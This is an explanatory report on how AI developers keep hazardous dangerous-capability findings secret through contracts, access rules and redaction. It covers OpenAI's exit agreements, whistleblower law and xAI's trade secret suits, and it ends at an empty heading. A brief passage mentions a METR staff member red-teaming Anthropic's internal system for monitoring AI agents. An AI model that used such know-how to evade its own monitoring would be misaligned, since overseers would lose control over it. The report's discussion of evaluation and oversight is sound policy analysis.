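# How AI developers keep hazardous findings secret without state enforcement

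## What AI developers withhold, from whom, and by what means

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build AI models that write software and answer scientific questions at an expert level. They also test those models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. Sometimes a test produces a hazardous finding, such as that a model gives sound advice on making a biological weapon or breaks into a computer network without help. The company decides who else may learn of the finding, because in most cases publishing it is not in itself a crime.

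Researchers call the tests dangerous capability evaluations. In a benchmark, the model answers a fixed set of questions. In a red-teaming exercise, specialists try to push the model into harmful behaviour. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Developers publish some of the results in a system card (some companies call it a model card), the report that accompanies a model's release. They also compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their own safety policies call for stronger safeguards. The same company therefore writes the policy, runs or commissions the tests, and edits the report.

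### Five layers of a finding

Take an invented model, K. Its developer wants to know whether K could help a person with a first degree in biology to plan the production of a dangerous virus. The testers switch off K's safeguards, connect it to scientific databases and spend three weeks refining their prompts. K then writes a plan that two virologists judge workable. The developer now holds five things:

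1. the fact that it ran the test;
2. the verdict, which is that K has crossed a capability threshold;
3. the scores;
4. the method for drawing out the ability, which specialists call elicitation;
5. the harmful output, in this case the plan itself.

The developer can publish any of these and withhold the rest. Some would do far more harm than others if published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

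The plan is the easy case, because anyone who obtains it can use it without K, and repairing K later doesn't take it back. Bostrom calls specific material like this a data hazard, and one of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The public gains almost nothing from reading the plan, but a few specialists need it to confirm that it would work. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish at least one sample question and answer with the dangerous parts removed. Their mock-up keeps the structure of the question, removes the pathogen's name and replaces the protocol with a note that it had four steps and roughly 600 words, so a reader can still judge how demanding the task was.

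Specialists disagree about how much developers should disclose about elicitation. With the prompts and tool set-up, a stranger could repeat the result on K, or try the same approach on another model with weaker safeguards. But a low score means little to a reader who does not know how hard the testers tried. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorted the parts of a biological evaluation into public, trusted-expert and private tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It put elicitation in the trusted-expert tier, but recorded in a footnote that many experts wanted it public. As a compromise, it suggested that a developer might publish the hours spent, or general principles such as the use of tools, and share further detail only with trusted parties. McCaslin and colleagues favour more openness. They want the prompts,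 tools and resource limits in the system card, and accept an omission only if an independent body has seen the missing detail and vouches for it in the card.

Scores are much less dangerous to publish, and outsiders need them to check a verdict. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a fictional model that averages 47.3 per cent under standard conditions, and 63.7 per cent when the testers add supporting software, raise the resource limits and count the best of five attempts. Elsewhere, their standard includes a sample cut-off under which a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested. If that cut-off were applied to the fictional model, the verdict would depend on which average the developer published.

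The verdict on K is the part that others act on, because governments and other firms can prepare defences once they know that a model of this strength exists. But the verdict could also point malicious users to the right model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore favours publishing general risk levels but advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness when the result could significantly increase biological risk. It makes an exception for models already available to the public.

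The last thing a developer can withhold is the fact that it ran a test. Disclosing this is usually harmless, since developers announce in their safety policies that they test for biological risks. It becomes sensitive when the test concerns a route to harm that few people have thought of. Bostrom distinguishes an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough to guide a capable person, from an attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. But the public has an interest in knowing which tests were run, because nobody can ask for the results of a test they have never heard of. A developer could disclose selectively by running ten tests and reporting only the seven with reassuring results, and outsiders could not tell it apart from a developer that ran only seven.

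How much a developer should publish also depends on the result. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum argue for more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to test the claim and there is less to misuse. Once a model crosses a threshold, researchers may keep most of the detail private. This approach is sensible, but if a developer publishes everything when its models stay below the threshold and much less when they cross it, readers can infer the result from the missing detail. Bostrom similarly warned that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable.

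### The audiences

A developer can withhold a finding from its own staff, outside evaluators, rivals, governments or the public. It decides separately for each audience, and sometimes shares a finding with a less trusted audience while withholding it from a more trusted one.

Inside the company, a finding may go to everyone or only to a few named people. Outside evaluators are specialist organisations or government institutes that test models at the developer's invitation. Many can only send queries to a model and read the replies, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access has since widened in some cases. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a model-testing organisation, spent three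 weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems.

Rivals may learn more than the public does. The Frontier Model Forum counts other developers among the trusted parties for its middle tier, alongside government agencies and selected researchers. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that competitors may find it in their own interest to share risk thresholds. A threshold reveals little about how a company builds its models, whereas an elicitation method may reveal a good deal.

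Governments depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind stated an "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this passage, notes that the company would decide what to share and that the framework did not commit it to publishing evaluation reports. California has gone further with SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests because they are exempt from the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

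Governments also keep findings from one another. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) advises the British and American AI institutes to share evaluation standards freely with their counterparts abroad, decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, and withhold results on unreleased models by default.

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure after an embedded assessment: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence. They warn that a statement alone can create a false sense of security, because readers may take the company's participation as proof that its practices are adequate.

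### The instruments, and the meaning of "without state enforcement"

Developers rely mainly on contracts, access rules, redaction and agreements between firms. The most important contract is the nondisclosure agreement, in which an employee or evaluator promises not to reveal specified information. It binds only the people who sign it. Access rules limit which staff can open a file or query an unreleased model, so fewer people have information they could leak. Developers also redact passages from documents before publication, and may or may not mark where they removed text. Agreements between firms set the terms on which rivals exchange findings. The Frontier Model Forum announced one in March 2025.

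State secrets have stronger protection because criminal law covers classified information no matter who holds it. In the United States, for example, it is a crime to knowingly publish classified information about the government's code-breaking, even for someone who never signed a secrecy agreement. A company's findings normally have no such protection. If an employee of K's developer posts the scores online, the company can dismiss and sue that employee. But a journalist who prints the scores has signed no agreement and normally commits no crime by printing them.

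Secrecy without state enforcement means secrecy that rests on contracts, civil suits and the company's control of its own information, with no criminal penalty for publication as such. Courts still enforce the contracts, but only when the company sues, and often after the secret is out. Stealing a trade secret can also be a crime, so an employee who copies files before leaving may be prosecuted. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because American law restricts information about their design even when a private person produces it. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to publish, allows them to redact, and sets no penalty for anyone else who reveals the redacted material.

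### Three motives

A developer may withhold a finding to prevent misuse, protect a commercial lead or avoid embarrassment. From the information holder's perspective, Bostrom calls these dangers enemy hazard, intellectual property hazard and embarrassment hazard. Embarrassment here includes legal exposure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarises a workshop where liability came up as a basic obstacle because, without some protection from it, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would make everyone better aware of a risk.

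One redaction can serve all three motives. Suppose the developer redacts the paragraph on elicitation in K's system card. The hidden text would help a malicious reader repeat the result. It would also help a competitor, since techniques that draw out dangerous biology can also draw out useful biology. Thurnherr makes the general point that safety research and capability research cannot be cleanly separated. The text might also show that the three weeks of testing began only after staff were using K in their daily work. The developer can truthfully cite the risk of misuse without mentioning the other two reasons.

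Limiting the grounds for redaction does not fully prevent developers from hiding embarrassing findings. The law firm ZwillGen lists the grounds under SB 53 as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Embarrassment is not on the list, but an embarrassing passage will often qualify under another ground. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in 2026 that a developer could redact security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or third-party confidential material from an embedded evaluator's report, but never a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive material weakens this safeguard, since almost any failing can hurt sales. The terms for an outside investigation at OpenAI that summer were looser. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed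 description of the investigation's scope and terms.

Outsiders have good reason to ask what AI developers withhold, given what companies in other industries have hidden. McCaslin and colleagues write that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, while many patients faced a substantial cardiovascular risk.

### Four questions for every case

Did the secret hold? For how long? What broke it? Could an outsider check the reason that the company gave?

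How long a finding must stay secret depends on the layer. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that details of a model's specific vulnerability may circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. K's plan for the virus would have to stay secret indefinitely. The cause of a breach also matters, because each instrument guards against different causes. A nondisclosure agreement may deter an employee from talking, but it doesn't protect against a misconfigured server or a rival who makes the same discovery independently.

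The last question is the hardest to answer, but several proposals address it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that an independent body read the withheld details and attest to them. Evaluators can state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. According to the compliance site PolicyRisk, SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions and keep the unredacted records for five years, which would at least let a later investigator compare the two versions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a formal procedure for ruling on claims that information is too hazardous to publish.

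Independent checking remains rare even when secrecy does not prevent it. In a small pilot, Navaie examined ten published papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. Readers of redacted documents may not know where information is missing. METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on nonpublic information from four developers, acknowledged that some supporting context had been left out but did not mark each omission.

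## OpenAI's exit agreements, and the limits of confidentiality contracts

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. They had already earned this equity by staying for a set time, and technology workers generally treat vested equity like salary they have already received. The contracts became public, so the case shows in unusual detail how an AI developer can use contracts to keep people quiet.

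### The exit papers

The threat to the equity rested on OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which the chief executive, Sam Altman, signed in April 2023. The agreement governs a holding company for OpenAI equity. It gave a departing member 60 days to deliver a general release of claims, which is a promise not to sue. Otherwise the company would cancel the member's units, its name for shares. Employers often ask for a release of claims when they offer severance pay.

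The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to leavers went much further. A cover letter repeated the 60-day condition. The attached "General Release" contained the promise not to sue, and promises not to disparage OpenAI to any third party and to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". The ban on disparagement also had no end date, and it had no exception for true statements. A leaver could show the terms to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but was liable if any of them disclosed them. In return, the leaver kept the vested units and received nothing else. The offer lapsed after seven days.

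Vox reporter Kelsey Piper obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents and found that OpenAI pushed back when people asked for more time before signing their exit agreements. One employee who wanted two more weeks was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Another hired a lawyer and declined to sign. The company then changed its threat, saying he would keep his units but could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Exclusion could leave him with equity worth millions of dollars that he could not sell.

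### From one refusal to a federal complaint

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign the exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. On 11 May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he had given up equity equal to about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises insiders, cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from his first day at work.

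OpenAI had used lifelong non-disparagement terms since at least 2017 and had tied them to equity since 2019. Hardly anyone outside the company knew, because almost everyone who had seen the terms had promised to keep them secret. They became public within a week of Kokotajlo's comment, when Vox described the agreements on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published documents signed by him and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, though a signature doesn't prove that someone read every clause. OpenAI gave no direct answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge.

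On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the obligation "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as NBC Los Angeles reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing a majority of past employees.

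Outsiders had trouble confirming even that. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed and found only five who had publicly reported their release. The post named former staff who had moved to outside evaluators and to the British and American AI safety institutes, where they might have to judge OpenAI's models. Readers of their work could not tell whether they were free to criticize the company. One former employee replied that the release email had lifted the ban on disparagement but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they had asked OpenAI for permission before commenting. Piper replied that she was confident the company had released nearly everyone, although people who left before 2019 sometimes had to ask. Her account is the better evidence, since she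 had spoken to many former employees, while the post relied mainly on the lack of public statements.

On 4 June thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind; six withheld their names. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it, while confidentiality agreements stop staff from filling the gap. They asked companies to:

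1. stop using non-disparagement agreements against risk-related criticism, and stop threatening vested equity over it;
2. create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. let staff criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. refrain from retaliating against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

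The signatories accepted that an employee should use an adequate anonymous channel first, and should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily.

The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, became public in July. Unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's severance, nondisclosure and employment agreements illegally discouraged reports to federal authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), who had obtained their letter to the SEC's chairman, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked for the revised agreements, the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities, and a list of any SEC investigations.

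OpenAI's spokesperson replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency and that the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company also promised five other senators it would not enforce such agreements. When those senators asked whether it would give up the power to exclude critics from tender offers, OpenAI did not answer the question and said only that it had never cancelled vested equity.

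The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint. It rarely confirms its investigations, so it may have closed the file, settled the matter informally or never opened a case.

### What each clause does

The General Release combined several instruments that are easy to run together.

OpenAI's nondisclosure clause covered "proprietary information", a category that included data, know-how, policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". For the invented model K, such a clause would cover both the virus plan and the fact that the company began testing K only after staff had started using it. The clause makes no distinction between hazardous and embarrassing details. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. A test schedule wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but a clause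 this broad would normally forbid an employee to reveal it.

A non-disparagement clause bars criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts. A former employee who read K's system card and called the tests careless could be in breach. Non-disparagement adds almost no protection against misuse, because anyone who reveals a dangerous detail has already broken the nondisclosure clause. Outsiders can therefore conclude, without seeing any secret, that a company that demands this promise is protecting its reputation.

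Confidentiality agreements may silence more people than the disparagement clause does. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR wrote in the discussion of Scholl's post that confidentiality agreements, the informal power of AI companies and the wish to look neutral all held back criticism more than the clause did. The former employee had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

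If a signatory broke either promise, OpenAI could seek damages, its legal costs, the return of the equity and an injunction (a court order to stop), but it would first have to prove the breach. If a former employee refused to sign, the company could cancel their units after 60 days without proving a breach, and the former employee would have to bring a case to get them back.

In arbitration, both sides agree to take their disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge or jury. This keeps the evidence out of an open courtroom, but it doesn't forbid any speech. If a former employee sued anyway, OpenAI could ask the court to send the case to arbitration and, if it won, recover its costs. The release let either side go to court for an injunction, since an arbitrator may be too slow to stop an imminent leak.

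All of this discourages people from speaking. Suppose a former employee holds units worth $2 million and sees a one-in-ten chance of losing them by speaking. Speaking then has an expected cost of $200,000 before legal fees, and brings no payment. The clause can deter them even if it is invalid. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a US Government Accountability Office report that found sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they can't be enforced, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

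Once someone has published a finding, the same remedies achieve little. Contract damages compensate the company for its own loss. If a stranger used K's plan to start an outbreak, the harm to the victims would far exceed that loss, and no engineer could pay for it. A court can issue an injunction ordering the employee to stop talking, but this would not retrieve the copies strangers have already made.

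The company also has to know whom to sue. AIWI identified sixteen cases in about a year in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists. In one, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked material.

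### What a contract cannot forbid

American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a whistleblower on public policy grounds, but LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that even a lawyer will often struggle to predict the result. Employees get more certainty from a statute or regulation that names the reports a company may not block.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding people who want to report possible securities law violations to the agency's staff. Writing a restrictive agreement can itself break the rule, even if the company never enforces it and nobody stays silent because of it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) lists more recent fines for employment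 agreements that discouraged whistleblowing.

OpenAI's 2024 release allowed former staff to give information to any state or federal agency, but it required them to waive any money they might recover as a result. The SEC pays awards to successful whistleblowers, and the wording left it unclear whether a signatory could keep one, which is enough to discourage a report. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that Grassley said the company's practices appeared to chill the right to "receive due compensation" as well as the right to speak.

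California's general whistleblower statute protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. The state's SB 53 also covers some dangers that involve no violation. Since January 2026, a developer of the most advanced models may not use a contract to stop certain employees from disclosing a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". This must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The same protection applies to reports that the developer has violated SB 53.

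SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they disclose to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or power to deal with the problem. The press and the public are not among the protected recipients, so Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, is too generous when it describes the law as stopping companies from barring employees from speaking publicly. The same lawyers object that the law does not expressly let a whistleblower recover lost earnings or compensation for distress, so an employee could win a case and still lose money.

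European law protects more people, but only when they report a suspected breach of the law. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered infringements of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and employers cannot remove its protections by contract. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. They may go to the press if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the authorities fail to act in time. Staff who work in the EU will benefit most, because national courts there apply the directive.

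The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even where nobody has broken a law. It would override nondisclosure, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements, and workers who proved retaliation could recover their jobs and lost pay. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had enacted neither by 20 August 2026. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

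Even if Congress passed the bill, an employee in Kokotajlo's position might not be protected. Sayidali and colleagues note that the text does not expressly list the loss of vested equity as a form of retaliation, so a court would have to decide whether it counts. They also criticise the bill because it makes silencing agreements unenforceable but does not follow the SEC in making it an offence to impose them.

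In the meantime, much depends on company policy. Anthropic stopped using similar non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements in mid-2024. According to AIWI's summary of the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 index of AI companies, Anthropic was the only company in the index to state explicitly that its agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers had disclosed no such protection.

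### A bioweapons result, and no broken law

Suppose that K's developer releases the model with safeguards and redacts the biological verdict from its public documents on grounds of public safety, which SB 53 permits. The company has broken no law, but one of the testers believes that the safeguards are easy to get around and that the authorities should know what K can do.

LawAI uses a similar example to show a gap in California's general statute, which does not protect the tester unless she has a violation to report. The SEC's rule helps only if she suspects that the company misled investors or otherwise broke securities law. The EU directive would protect her if she reasonably but mistakenly believed that the company had infringed the AI Act, but not if she knew that it had complied.

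SB 53 lets her take the result to the Attorney General, because expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the dangers it names. The company may not enforce her nondisclosure agreement to stop her. She needs reasonable cause to believe that K poses this danger, and the company will reply that its safeguards contain it. Her case is much weaker if she accepts that the safeguards work and objects only that the public deserved to know.

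Small changes to the facts remove the protection. A software engineer who found the score in a shared folder probably does not hold a job that qualifies. An outside virologist who graded K's answers is not an employee. A result about conventional explosives would probably fall outside the law, as LawAI noted of an earlier draft of the law.

The company also has a serious interest in confidentiality. The tester may be wrong about the safeguards, or may not know that her employer has already briefed the government in private. If the law protected every public disclosure about a risky model, she could lawfully post the virus plan to prove her point. LawAI warns that such a law could help hostile groups or states reproduce dangerous abilities, and would let rivals obtain a developer's secrets by hiring its staff.

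A sensible compromise would protect people who disclose the verdict more readily than those who disclose the plan, because officials can act on the verdict alone. SB 53 doesn't make this distinction and relies on limiting who may receive the information. The EU directive comes closer, since it lifts confidentiality only where the person reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. LawAI recommends designating a government office experienced in handling sensitive material to receive disclosures, which would also make a leak by the recipient less likely.

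A protected report does not guarantee a response. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to seek penalties for violations, but this example involves no violation. If the office does nothing with the report, the tester's remaining option is to tell a journalist, and her nondisclosure agreement fully applies to that disclosure.

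## xAI's lawsuits over trade secrets, and what the law protects

A company can sue people who break its confidentiality contracts. Under trade secret law, it can also sue a rival that never signed one, if the rival knowingly obtained or used a stolen secret. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought both kinds of claim in 2025. It quickly won a court order against an engineer who had signed its contracts, but it has lost twice against OpenAI, the rival that offered him a job.

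### Xuechen Li and the copied files

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and helped train Grok. In the summer of 2025 he sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged in its *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, the day he received the last of the money from the share sale. It said he renamed and compressed the files first, and deleted his browser history and system logs. Li resigned on 28 July.

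On his last day, Li signed a certificate saying he had returned everything. xAI noticed the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software that watches for data leaving the company. By xAI's account, Li admitted taking the files in two meetings and a handwritten statement, with his criminal defence lawyer present. He then agreed to let investigators search his accounts, but xAI found that he had changed the password to the most important one on 11 August. His lawyer said Li did not remember the new password. Konduparty (2026) reported that Li has denied wrongdoing in the case.

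xAI described the files publicly only in general terms, such as "cutting-edge AI technologies", since a detailed description would have given the secrets away. It said that trade secrets protect nearly everything it develops, and named model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, tuning methods, system prompts and know-how. Safety tests are not on that list, and an outsider can't tell whether Li's files included any.

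Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts within three business days, for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. If he refused any step because it might incriminate him, the judge would hear argument on whether to compel him. The risk was real because Li also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025). OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

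The order came 39 days after the alleged copying. That may be soon enough to keep source code out of a rival's product, but it would be far too late to keep K's virus plan secret, because a thief could post it online in minutes.

### The elements of the Defend Trade Secrets Act

xAI sued both Li and OpenAI under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The Act covers all kinds of business, scientific and technical information, provided that it has "independent economic value, actual or potential". That value must exist because other people who could profit from the information do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A training method that would take a rival a year to work out qualifies. A method that any competent engineer could copy from published papers does not, however carefully its owner hides it.

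The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. xAI listed staff training, background checks, encrypted laptops and signed employee agreements. In its answer to the second suit, OpenAI (2025) replied that xAI had staff use personal messaging apps for work and sometimes kept sending company information to former employees' devices. The measures need not be perfect, but access rules help a company in court as well as limiting leaks, because a developer that lets every employee open K's test results will find it harder to argue later that they were secret.

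Finally, someone must have misappropriated the secret, which means acquiring, disclosing or using it wrongfully. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. A person who gets the secret from the thief is also liable if they knew or had reason to know how the thief got it.

Independent discovery is a complete defense to a trade secret claim, and so is reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. A rival that pays for access to K and finds by experiment how to draw out its knowledge of viruses has taken no trade secret, although it may have broken K's terms of use. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made trade secret claims easier to defend against. It overturned a $40 million verdict against the manufacturer XP Power, as Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's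 $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reported. The trial court had wrongly told jurors that XP Power had to prove that someone could have lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered the claimed secrets.

The Act also shields whistleblowers from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity extends to court filings under seal, but not to disclosures to the press or reports of a danger that involves no violation. An employer that fails to tell an employee about the immunity cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee.

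An owner who wins can obtain an injunction, and compensation for its own loss and the defendant's gain. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can also award up to twice that amount as punishment, plus legal fees. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order the material seized before the defendant hears of the suit. A judge cannot use the Act to keep someone out of a job merely because of what they know, since that would have the effect of a noncompete agreement.

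Congress wrote the Act to protect investment, so public safety is not among the elements. A company has less reason to spend years on a method if a departing employee can hand it to a rival. This reasoning applies equally to a soft drink recipe, a vaccine process and a way of making K describe pathogens. In its suit against Li, xAI claimed injury to the value of its secrets, its competitive advantage, its business and its reputation. When it had to argue that an injunction would also serve the public interest, it cited innovation, competition and lawful business practices.

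### What xAI had to show about OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to get at its secrets, and had enticed Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit (2)* (2025).

Part of the dispute concerned an OpenAI recruiter who had written to the engineers on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. xAI suggested that a link she sent Li the day before the alleged copying led to cloud storage. OpenAI answered that the link led to a recruiting portal with documents about pay and benefits, where Li could not upload anything. OpenAI also said it requires new employees to promise not to bring in a former employer's confidential information. Before the suit, it had asked xAI what the missing material was so that it could check its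 own systems, but xAI had not replied.

Lin dismissed an amended complaint on 24 February 2026. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lin wrote that "allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent", as Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reported.

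The trade secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler (2026) explained in *XAI V. OpenAI* where the case fell short. xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received any of the secrets or built them into its systems. The engineers had copied files while discussing jobs with the same recruiter, but that did not show that she had asked them to. xAI also could not hold OpenAI responsible as Li's employer, because he never worked there. xAI had earlier won an order keeping Li out of OpenAI, which hurt its case by removing any basis for arguing that he had used the files there.

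Other xAI employees joined OpenAI, but California courts reject the theory that a new employee in a similar job will inevitably disclose an old employer's secrets. Before the hearing, Judge Lin considered whether she could infer that one of them had used xAI's information. She said that doing so would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

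Tishler lists evidence that might have been enough: a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential files, a job offer that depended on them, or an OpenAI system that reflected xAI's work. OpenAI would hold most of this evidence, and the case had not reached the stage at which a court would make OpenAI hand over its records. xAI asked for six months to investigate. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Lin refused on 9 March because xAI should have investigated before suing.

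Even with access to OpenAI's records, xAI would have struggled to prove use. Nobody can look at a finished model and see whose code or methods went into it, whereas the theft of a customer list becomes apparent when a rival starts calling the customers. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Beck Reed Riden expects proof of use to be among the hardest questions in such cases. A stolen elicitation method would be even harder to trace, since a rival could use it in private tests and never put it into a product.

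In March xAI filed a new complaint that relied on Li's dealings with OpenAI while it was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it on 15 June, this time without permission to try again. xAI had not shown that Li revealed trade secrets in a presentation he gave during the hiring process, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Nor had it shown that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin regarded questions about past projects as a routine part of hiring, and wrote that a contrary ruling could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

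xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Appeals there often take a year or more, and the dismissal stands unless the court reverses it. The June ruling did not settle whether Li stole anything, because xAI's claims against him are a separate case.

Under the rulings, a developer has a remedy against an employee who copies files but very little recourse against the company that hires the employee. If one of K's testers moved to a rival and described the three weeks of testing in an interview, the developer would have to show that the rival sought or knowingly received its secrets, and ordinary interview questions would not be enough to show this.

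### Linwei Ding and the criminal route

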